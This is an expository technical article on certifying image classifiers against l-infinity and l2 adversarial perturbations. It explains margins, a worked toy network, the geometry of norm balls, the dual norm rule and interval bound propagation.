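# Certifying neural networks against l-infinity and l2 adversarial perturbations over continuous input regions

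## What it means to certify a whole region of inputs

A neural network image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten. In the early 2010s, researchers found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, could change the prediction. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes a repeating pattern that followed, in which a new defence withstands existing attacks until stronger or better-tuned ones weaken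 it. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input, up to a stated size, can change the prediction, and it is meant to end this cycle for that input.

Stating a size takes a norm, a way of measuring how long a list of changes is. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole list. All inputs within a distance r of an image x, by the chosen norm, make up the norm ball of radius r around x. The set of perturbations that a certificate has to cover is its threat model, which here means an l-infinity ball, an l2 ball or both. (The two shapes call for different mathematics, which the next section takes up.)

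Now write f_k(x) for the score of class k, and let y be the class that the network predicts at x. The margin at some other input x' is the score of y there minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x') = f_y(x') − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x')

The class y stays fixed while x' moves about, so the prediction holds for as long as m(x') is positive. The claim to prove is then

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r: m(x') > 0.

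This condition must hold at each of the infinitely many points in the ball, but it can be reduced to a condition on a single number. The scores of an ordinary network vary continuously with the input, so the margin reaches a minimum somewhere in the ball, and the condition holds exactly when that minimum is above zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as a double minimum over the points of the ball and the other classes, which for CIFAR-10 means nine minimisation problems per image.

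Nobody needs the exact minimum, though. Any number that is provably no higher than the minimum, and is itself above zero, settles the matter. Testing an input also gives a bound, but from the wrong side:

proved lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ margin at any tested input

Attacks push the right-hand end down and certification methods push the left-hand end up. If an attack reaches zero, it has found a counterexample, an input in the ball where the prediction fails. (Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, count a margin of exactly zero as a failure too, and the same convention applies here.)

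### A network small enough to draw

Real networks are too large for anyone to see where the minimum lies, so a toy one will serve as a running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. Class A always scores 2. Class B scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where the ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in networks of this kind, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The margin of A over B is

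g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At the origin g equals 2 and the network predicts A. The two diagonals x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 cut the plane into four wedges, and within each wedge g is linear:

| Wedge | Active units | g(x) | Where g reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | none | 2 | nowhere |
| Right | both | 2 − 2·x1 | x1 = 1 |
| Upper | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 2 |
| Lower | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 = 2 |

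Together, the pieces form a decision boundary made up of a vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1) and two rays. One ray extends up and to the left from the top of the segment, and the other extends down and to the left from the bottom. The origin lies to the left of the segment, in the region classified as A.

The distance from the origin to this boundary, and so the true radius, is 1 in both norms. In Euclidean distance, the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), and the sloping rays come no closer than √2. In the l-infinity norm, every point of the vertical segment is at distance 1 and no boundary point is nearer. The l2 ball of radius 1 (a disc) therefore touches the boundary at one point, while the l-infinity ball (a square) touches it along its whole right side. The lowest margin over either ball of radius r is 2 − 2r, which gives a tie at r = 1, so a certificate exists for every radius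 below 1 and for none from 1 upwards. Later sections apply each deterministic method to this network, and the gap between the radius a method certifies and 1 measures how loose that method is.

### Why passing tests is not a proof

The toy network is not safe throughout the l2 ball of radius 1.01, because a sliver of that disc extends past x1 = 1. The sliver is only about 1/1,700 of the disc's area, so even with just two inputs, a thousand random test points have a better than even chance of all missing it.

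No conceivable computer could test every 8-bit image in a typical l-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, all integers from 0 to 255, and the common radius of 8/255 lets each value move up to eight steps either way. If every value is at least eight steps from both 0 and 255, each has 17 possible settings, so the ball holds 17^3072 distinct images, about 10^3780. A machine testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

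Serious attacks search deliberately rather than sampling at random. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard one, computes which direction in input space lowers the margin fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats, usually from several random starting points. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is a common benchmark. These attacks find counterexamples that random sampling would never hit, and a single counterexample proves that the region is not robust. But a failed attack, as Li and colleagues observe, gives no mathematical guarantee about the region it searched, so a verifier still has to check that region.

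Even a long attack can miss counterexamples that exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks, planting ten counterexamples in each while training it to resist PGD everywhere else. They then attacked each planted case with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 escaped every attack, even though the networks had only 10 to 75 inputs, far fewer than any photograph. In the two networks where the team measured it, the hidden points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the decision boundary, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5, so the pockets of wrong predictions were very shallow. Networks with deliberately planted flaws are not typical, and the experiment can't show how often ordinary training leaves such pockets. It does show that they can exist in networks that pass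 much heavier testing than most published models receive.

Finitely many samples can prove the claim only if there is a limit on how much the margin can change between them. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) sets out the argument. Suppose each class score has a Lipschitz constant K, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K·d. If a grid with spacing t in each of the n coordinates covers the ball, every point of the ball lies within h of a grid point, where h is t/2 in the l-infinity norm and √n·t/2 in the l2 norm. Between a grid point and any point within h of it, the score of the predicted class y can fall by at most K_y·h and the score of a rival class k can rise by at most K_k·h, so the margin over k drops by at most (K_y + K_k)·h. If the margin over every rival class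 exceeds this bound at every grid point, the prediction holds throughout the ball. Under the same condition, searching only the grid points finds the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within h.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes a similar trade for a linear approximation of a network's response. If a search over a sufficiently dense finite set of candidates finds no attack, this proves robustness, but for a smaller perturbation budget than the one searched. If the gaps in the set are a fraction s of the budget, the proof covers a fraction 1 − 2s of it.

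Grid search requires too many points to be practical. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves a guarantee of the same kind for grid search, but the number of points is the number of samples per coordinate raised to the power of the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, two samples per coordinate means 2^3072 points, or about 10^925. Wu and colleagues accept that the full search is intractable and instead compute upper and lower bounds that tighten the longer the program runs. The grid stays tractable only with a single sample per coordinate. It then contains just the original image, and the guarantee depends entirely on having a Lipschitz constant that is both proved and small. Lipschitz-bounded networks, covered in a later section, take this approach.

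### The continuous ball and the images a computer can store

The count of 10^3780 is finite because image files store integers. The ball in the for-all statement contains infinitely many points because networks work on real numbers, typically those integers divided by 255. The storable images in the ball are a subset of its points, so a proof that holds for the whole ball covers all of them.

The counterexample that a verifier or an attack returns, however, may lie between storable images, and rounding it to the nearest one can undo the misclassification. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) describes this happening to attacks that stop just across the class boundary, where rounding sometimes returns the image to its true class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a widely used family of attacks, handles this by optimising over real numbers, rounding the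 result, and then searching neighbouring integer images if rounding has made the attack fail.

Rounding pixels to storable values can eliminate many of the adversarial images a tool finds. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 open-source tools at their default settings and rounded the resulting adversarial images. Some images from 14 of the tools were no longer adversarial. The verifier MIPVerify produced counterexamples for 42% of 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and none were still adversarial after rounding. For another verifier, Planet, rounding reduced the rate from 100% to 46% on 20 images. The samples were small and the tools ran on different networks, so the percentages are a poor basis for comparing the tools. Even a verifier that always finds a counterexample when one exists among real-valued inputs may report a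 failure that no storable image reproduces.

Certifying the whole continuous ball errs on the safe side. It is a stricter test than the stored files require, so some images miss out on a certificate they could have had. The extra strictness is sometimes useful, because resizing or other preprocessing can produce input values that are not multiples of 1/255. Treating the network's own arithmetic as exact, however, can be unsafe. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TORCHLEAN* that a proof over exact real numbers may fail for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network, a problem covered in a later section.

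### What a verifier can answer

Most verifiers work at a fixed radius r. The user supplies a network, an image and r, and the program tries to prove or disprove the for-all statement for that radius. The annual competition for these tools uses the same format. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, for example one digit image at one radius. The tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and supply a counterexample, or stop without an answer.

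A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that changes somewhere in the ball. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A certificate is worth having only if the verifier is sound. Every method in the later sections aims for soundness in theory, though randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, allows a small, chosen probability of error. Bugs can still break soundness in practice, and Zhou and colleagues planted their counterexamples to catch unsound verifiers.

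A verifier can be useful without being complete. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so complete tools can take exponentially long in the worst case. An incomplete verifier replaces the network's exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the property is proved if this larger set satisfies it; otherwise the answer is "unknown", though the true network may well satisfy the property. On the toy network, an incomplete method might prove the claim at r = 0.6 and return "unknown" at r = 0.8, where the claim is also true. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence of fragility, though readers can easily take it that way when a results table shows only the certified share.

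Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such quick check for an answer of "holds". Ladner and colleagues note that the truth about an instance is generally unknown in advance. When tools in the competition disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a failure, and its answer counts if its counterexample is valid. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

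Other methods return a certified radius, within which they prove that the prediction is constant. If the method is sound, this radius never exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that a fixed-radius verifier can also produce a certified radius by bisection. On the toy network, a complete verifier starting from the range 0 to 2 would find a counterexample at 1, then prove robustness at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1 from below. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, because the adversarial example it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one.

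### From single images to a figure for the network

A certificate concerns one input. To describe a whole network, researchers fix a radius and count over a test set, and three different quantities come up:

- *True robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose prediction really is constant over the ball.
- *Certified accuracy* is the share that the network classifies correctly and a method certifies at that radius.
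- *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which all the attacks tried have failed.

On the same inputs at the same radius, with a sound verifier and attacks that stay inside the ball, these fall into a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Every certified, correctly classified input is truly robust, and no attack can succeed on a truly robust input. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them consists of inputs that no attack has broken and no verifier has certified. A complete verifier that finished on every input would close this gap.

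Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example in which both ends are visible. For one MNIST network under l-infinity perturbations, a tight but expensive relaxation certified 22% of the inputs. Running a cheaper method first, and the expensive one only where the cheap one failed, certified 36%, partly because the expensive solver often failed to converge when it worked alone. Their upper bound was 48%. So the true figure lies somewhere between 36% and 48%, and the rise from 22% came without any change to the network. (They use the name "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, the opposite of its meaning here, so the term is worth checking in any paper that uses it.)

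This is why certified accuracy measures the network and the verifier together. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool but offer no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have margins so thin that its certificates cover only very small perturbations. Melis and colleagues similarly observe that adversarial training, which trains a network on the output of attacks, often produces networks with good empirical robustness that verifiers struggle to certify. Among the robustly trained CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 radius ranges from 27% to 64%, compared with 82% to 94% on unaltered images. The AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy and don't by themselves give a lower bound.

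Ordinary accuracy is an even poorer guide to certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of inputs that a leading verifier could certify at an l-infinity radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The study used 100 test images per network and gave the verifier five minutes for each, so some of that spread may reflect how hard the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were. Either way, a certified accuracy from a single training run should be treated with some caution.

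Certified accuracy counts an input only if the network classifies it correctly and the prediction is certified. Both are required because a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. If the network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, a valid certificate may show that it predicts "dog" for every input in the ball. Checking correctness requires the true label, which a test set provides but a deployed system lacks. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the ball. Rotating the photograph slightly, or brightening all of it by more than the radius allows, can produce such an input even when a person would see the same picture.

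## How the l-infinity ball and the l2 ball differ

Which inputs a certificate covers depends on the norm as much as on the radius. Let δ = x' − x be the list of changes that turns an image x into another input x', with one entry δ_i for each of the d input values. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write the two norms from the previous section as

‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δ_i|

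‖δ‖2 = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_d²).

### A box and a round ball

Under an l-infinity radius r, each input value x_i can move anywhere between x_i − r and x_i + r, regardless of the others. The ball is therefore a product of d independent intervals, one per input. It is a square for two inputs, a cube for three and, in general, a hypercube with sides of length 2r, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it. Its faces are flat, and 2d linear inequalities describe it exactly. This shape suits methods that track an interval for each unit of a network. Mangal, Leino and colleagues point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, tested only l-infinity perturbations at the time.

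An l2 ball of radius r limits only the sum of the squared changes, which can be at most r². A larger change to one coordinate therefore leaves less room for changes to the others. The ball's surface is curved, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes the ball exactly.

On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled to [0, 1], an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows a faint change to every value, of up to eight 8-bit steps. An l2 radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, four values to change by a quarter of their range each, or all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3 steps each. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes l-infinity perturbations as small changes to all features, and l2 perturbations as spread out but still localised.

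An l2 limit allows large changes to a few values, and attacks make use of this. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, ran projected gradient descent with an l2 limit on CIFAR-10 networks. On an undefended network, the perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.83, and the largest change to any single value averaged 0.075. On a network trained to resist l-infinity attacks, the average length was still 0.83, but the largest change averaged 0.200. The attack had concentrated the perturbation on fewer values, with the largest change far above the l-infinity limit of 0.03 that the training had targeted.

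### Converting a radius from one norm to the other

Two inequalities connect the norms:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The l2 norm of a perturbation is at least its l-infinity norm, because the largest squared change is one of the terms in the sum of squares. It is at most √d times the l-infinity norm, where d is the number of input values, because the sum has d terms, none larger than the largest squared change. Neither bound can be improved, because the two norms are equal when only one value changes, and the l2 norm is √d times the l-infinity norm when all values change by the same amount.

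In d dimensions, the l2 ball of radius r lies inside the l-infinity ball of radius r, which lies inside the l2 ball of radius √d·r. A certificate for a region covers everything inside it. An l-infinity certificate of radius r is therefore also an l2 certificate of radius r, and an l2 certificate of radius R is an l-infinity certificate of radius R/√d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is √3072, or about 55.4, so these conversions lose a great deal:

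| Starting point | Equivalent requirement or guarantee |
|---|---|
| To cover an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 | an l2 certificate of 1.74 |
| To cover an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 | an l2 certificate of 0.435 |
| An l2 certificate of 0.5 | guarantees 2.3/255 in l-infinity |
| An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 | guarantees 0.031 in l2 |

The loss grows with image size. Classifiers commonly take in ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values and a √d of about 388. At that size, an l2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255, which is too small to cover a change of one 8-bit step to every value.

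These conversions are worst-case bounds, and a particular network may do much better. The toy network from the previous section has a true radius of 1 in both norms, but its l2 radius alone would guarantee an l-infinity radius of only 1/√2, or about 0.71. Gaps of the worst-case order do occur, however. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* constructs a two-class problem in which a classifier that learns the ideal boundary for l-infinity robustness has poor l2 robustness. The l2 distance from the data to that boundary is smaller than the distance to the ideal l2 boundary by a factor that grows like √d. A similar factor limits randomized smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that standard techniques cannot certify l-infinity radii much beyond the order of 1/√d.

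### Balls of equal volume

Some researchers match the two norms by volume instead. A box of radius e has volume (2e)^d. An l2 ball of radius R has volume R^d · π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial; *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) states this formula for radius 1. Setting the two volumes equal gives

R = (2e/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ e · √(2d/(π·2.718)).

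For CIFAR-10, the l2 ball with the same volume as an l-infinity ball of radius e has a radius of about 26.8e by the approximation and 26.86e by the exact formula. An l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 therefore has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius 0.84, but an l2 ball needs about twice that radius, 1.74, to contain it. Araujo and colleagues matched volumes this way to pair an l-infinity radius of 0.03 with an l2 radius of 0.8.

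A square and a disc of equal area mostly overlap. Araujo and colleagues proved that when an l-infinity ball (a box) and an l2 ball have equal volume, the fraction they share shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. The squared coordinates of a random point in the box average e²/3, so its l2 length is close to e·√(d/3), which is 32e for CIFAR-10, and rarely differs from that by more than e. The l2 ball of equal volume has radius 26.86e, so nearly the whole box lies outside it. The inequality in Araujo and colleagues' proof shows that the overlap is less than one trillionth of the volume. Conversely, a random point in the l2 ball typically exceeds the box's limit of e in about 120 of its 3,072 coordinates.

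Robustness in one norm can partly carry over to the other, even though the two balls hardly overlap. The overlap is measured by volume, which describes random points rather than the ones an attacker picks, and a network that resists one kind of change may resist another for the same reason. In the same paper's experiments with equal-volume balls, an undefended network had 0% accuracy under either attack. Training against l-infinity attacks raised accuracy under the l2 attack to 37%, compared with 52% for training against l2 attacks directly. These accuracies were measured against specific attacks and don't prove that the network is robust to others. A later section covers certifying both balls together.

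### The dual norm rule

The norm enters most certification methods through one calculation, which finds the lowest value of a linear function over a ball. Take the function w·x' + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A perturbation δ changes the function by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

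Over an lp ball of radius r, a linear function with weights w can fall by at most r·‖w‖_q from its value at the center, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the l-infinity ball, p is infinite, so 1/p is zero and q is 1. The dual norm is then ‖w‖1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the l2 ball, p and q are both 2, so the dual norm is ‖w‖2.

An attacker can cause the whole of that fall. In the l-infinity ball, moving every value by the full r against the sign of its weight lowers the function by r·(|w_1| + … + |w_d|), which is r·‖w‖1. In the l2 ball the best move is straight against the weight vector, δ = −r·w/‖w‖2, which lowers the function by r·‖w‖2. The bound is therefore exact:

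min over ‖x' − x‖_p ≤ r of (w·x' + b) = w·x + b − r·‖w‖_q

This formula replaces a minimum over infinitely many inputs with a single subtraction. Deep networks aren't linear, so many verifiers first bound the margin from below by a linear function of the input and then apply the formula, as Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) do in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. The next section explains how they obtain the linear function.

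### A linear classifier, solved exactly

A linear classifier needs no such preliminary step. Its score for class k is w_k·x + b_k, so the margin of the predicted class y over class k is itself linear, with weights w_y − w_k. Setting the lowest margin in the ball to zero and solving for r gives the exact distance to the boundary with class k:

r_k = (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q

The smallest r_k over the other classes is the true radius. Hein and Andriushchenko derive it as a special case of a guarantee for differentiable classifiers, which uses the largest gradient difference within a ball in place of the weights.

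To see how much the norm matters, consider two classifiers for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Each has two classes and a margin of 0.5 at the image in question, and in each the difference between the classes' weights has l2 norm 1. They differ only in how widely the weights are spread:

| Weights of the margin | l1 norm | l2 norm | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: 3,072 weights of size 0.018 | 55.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3/255) |
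| Sparse: 16 weights of size 0.25, the rest zero | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 (31.9/255) |

The l2 radii are identical, but the l-infinity radii differ by a factor of nearly 14. An l-infinity attacker can change every input coordinate by the full radius, and on the dense classifier all 3,072 changes can shift the output in the same direction. On the sparse classifier, 3,056 of those changes have no effect. For the dense classifier, dividing the l2 radius by √d gives the exact l-infinity radius, 0.5/55.4.

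The same formula gives the distances from the origin to the toy network's boundary. In the right-hand wedge the margin is 2 − 2·x1, with weights −2 and 0. The l1 and l2 norms of these weights are both 2, so the line x1 = 1 is at distance 1 in both l-infinity and l2. In the upper wedge the margin is 2 − x1 − x2, with weights −1 and −1. The l1 norm is still 2, but the l2 norm is √2, so the line x1 + x2 = 2 is at distance 1 in l-infinity and √2 in l2.

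ReLU networks consist of linear pieces like these. Croce and Hein (2019) show in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* that the formula gives the exact radius if the decision boundary calculated from the piece containing x is no farther from x than the edge of that piece. Otherwise, it certifies only as far as the edge. Four pieces of the toy network meet at the origin, so the distance to the edge there is zero and this method certifies nothing, although the true radius is 1.

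### What valid pixel values do to each ball

The calculations so far let inputs take any real value, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which removes part of the ball for many images. A black pixel, for instance, can only become brighter.

The l-infinity ball remains a box after this trimming. Each interval stops at 0 or 1, and the worst case for a linear function can still be found by treating each value separately. The l2 ball becomes a ball with flat slices cut off, and the dual norm formula is no longer exact. Once a value has reached 0 or 1, the attacker can use the remaining budget on other values. Hein and Andriushchenko solve the l2 problem for a linear classifier by moving each value in proportion to its weight, stopping it at 0 or 1, and increasing the common multiplier until the margin reaches zero. By sorting the points at which values reach their limits, they solve the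 problem for either norm in time proportional to d·log d.

In the dense example above, suppose that half the input values are already at the limit that blocks the harmful direction and the rest can still move. The attacker can then use only half the weights. The l1 norm of those weights is half the original, so the l-infinity radius doubles from 2.3/255 to 4.6/255. Their l2 norm falls only by a factor of √2, so the l2 radius rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

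A certificate that ignores the pixel limits is still sound, because it covers a larger region than necessary. The limits also don't improve the √d conversion for any radius r up to 0.5. Each pixel value can still change by the full r in at least one direction, so the part of the l-infinity ball within the limits contains an image at l2 distance √d·r.

### Radii in common use

Researchers mostly reuse the radii of earlier papers so that their results are comparable. For example, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) uses an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein chose smaller radii, in line with the certification literature of the time. All the radii below are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

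| Dataset | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l2 radius ÷ l-infinity radius | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | Croce and Hein |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 12.8 | Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 12.8 | Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 15.9 | Jiang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 26.7 | Araujo and colleagues |

Papers usually write the radius as ε whatever the norm, but radii in different norms measure different things, so an l2 ε of 0.5 is not necessarily a tougher test than an l-infinity ε of 0.031. Croce and Hein show that neither ball contains the other when the l2 radius is between 1 and √d times the l-infinity radius. Every pair in the table meets this condition, so whether a classifier passes one test does not determine whether it passes the other. The dense classifier above would fail an l-infinity test at 8/255, yet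 it holds for every l2 radius below 0.5. A classifier that depends on a single input value, and changes its answer when that value moves by 0.2, passes the l-infinity test at 8/255 but fails at an l2 radius of 0.5.

When an l2 perturbation is spread evenly over an image, the same radius changes each value less in a larger image. A radius of 0.5 moves each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and each value of a 224 by 224 colour image by a third of a step.

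### Norm balls as models of attackers

Researchers first used norm balls to approximate changes that people cannot see. Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls but acknowledge the common complaint that they model attackers as both too weak and too strong. The modeled attacker is too weak because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially designed eyeglasses and made classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs by sticking patches on them. The modeled attacker is also too strong because it can set every input value precisely, which requires complete control over what the network receives, and someone putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that control.

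Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in a norm ball is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. If an imperceptible change can alter the answer, the model has already failed, whatever other attacks exist. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once, and a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound. Norm balls can also help certify against other kinds of change, such as rotation, where a method can treat the angle as the input and put a ball around it.

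Jiang and colleagues found that training for certified robustness in both norms also improved certified robustness to geometric changes and patches, which the training had not included. The gains on CIFAR-10 were at most 6.8 percentage points for geometric changes and 16 for patches, so this is modest evidence that the benefits extend beyond the two balls.

Criticism of certificates is more about how people use them than about the mathematics. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater" if users take them for general protection. An attacker can switch to a norm that the certificate doesn't cover, or rotate the image. The radius alone is also a poor guide to risk. An l2 ball of radius 2 around an image might contain all the other images in one dataset and none in another. Certified radii are often so small that imperceptible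 attacks remain possible just outside them.

Cullen and colleagues also object that a deployed system can issue a valid certificate for an image that an attacker has already altered. Mangal and colleagues partly answer this in their account of certification at the time of use. If the altered image has a certificate of radius r and the original lies within r of it, the original would have received the same prediction as the altered one. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same if the attacker is known to stay within the certified bound.

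The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can know how much the attacker can change the input. An engineer may be able to justify a limit for sensor noise of known size, or for an attacker who must go unnoticed by a careful inspector. Neither norm provides a limit for an attacker who can print a sticker, and a larger certified radius does little to help.

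## Bounding the output layer by layer

The dual norm rule gives the exact minimum of a linear function over a ball. A deep network isn't linear, but it is made of simple steps. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each result, and an activation such as the ReLU then acts on each result separately. Bound propagation works through these steps one at a time to get a lower bound on the margin that holds over the whole ball. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a range for each unit forward from the input. Linear bound propagation works backward from the margin and ends with a linear function of the input, to which the dual norm rule applies.

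### Intervals, carried forward

IBP gives every unit an interval that contains all the values the unit can take over the ball. It is convenient to store an interval as a centre c and a radius ρ. For an l-infinity ball of radius r around an image x, the input intervals have centre x and radius r. An affine layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns them into

c' = W·c + b

ρ' = |W|·ρ

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The second line is the dual norm rule applied to one row at a time. If every input has radius r, a unit's radius is r times the l1 norm of its row of weights.

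The ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps the interval [c − ρ, c + ρ] to [ReLU(c − ρ), ReLU(c + ρ)]. The program then computes the new centre and radius for the next affine layer. Each affine layer takes two matrix products instead of one, so IBP requires about twice as much computation as running the network.

A hidden unit that raises the scores of two classes equally has no effect on the margin between them. But bounding the two scores separately uses the unit's lowest value for one class and its highest for the other, which loosens the bound on the margin. Verifiers avoid this by subtracting one class's final-layer weights from the other's before computing bounds.

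On the toy network, with each input between −r and r, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2r and 2r. After the ReLUs both lie between 0 and 2r, so

g(x) ≥ 2 − 2r − 2r = 2 − 4r.

IBP therefore certifies every l-infinity radius below 0.5, half the true value. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, illustrates IBP on 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), which is this network without its second ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, IBP gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact. Adding the second ReLU leaves the true minimum at 0 but lowers the IBP bound to −2. The first unit reaches its maximum at the corner (r, r) and the second at (r, −r). No single input maximizes both, but IBP bounds each unit separately and subtracts both maxima.

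### What one layer does to each ball

At the first affine layer, the IBP intervals are exact for an l-infinity ball. The inputs vary independently, so each unit reaches both ends of its interval at corners of the box.

IBP suits an l2 ball less well because it has to start from a box. The smallest box that contains an l2 ball of radius r is the l-infinity ball of the same radius, whose corners lie outside the l2 ball. A first-layer unit with the dense weights from the previous section, which have an l1 norm of 55.4 and an l2 norm of 1, moves by at most r in either direction over the l2 ball but can move by 55.4r over the box. On the toy network, boxing in the l2 ball gives the same bound as before, and so a certified l2 radius of 0.5.

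The first layer is easy to fix. Each of its units is a linear function of the input, so its exact radius over an l2 ball is r times the l2 norm of its weights. On the toy network, this radius is √2·r for both units, so the bound on the margin becomes 2 − 2√2·r and the certified l2 radius rises to 0.707. But the program can pass only intervals to the second layer, so from there it adds up absolute weights, as it would for an l-infinity ball.

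The toy network's first layer turns the l-infinity square into a diamond with corners at distance 2r from the origin, and the l2 disc into a disc of radius √2·r. The ReLUs then set negative coordinates to zero, which reduces the diamond to a right-angled triangle and the disc to a quarter disc. The largest sum of the two coordinates is 2r on both shapes, so a method that kept the exact shape would certify the true radius of 1 in both norms. IBP discards the shape and keeps only a square around it. At the square's outer corner, the sum is 4r for the triangle and 2.83r for the quarter disc.

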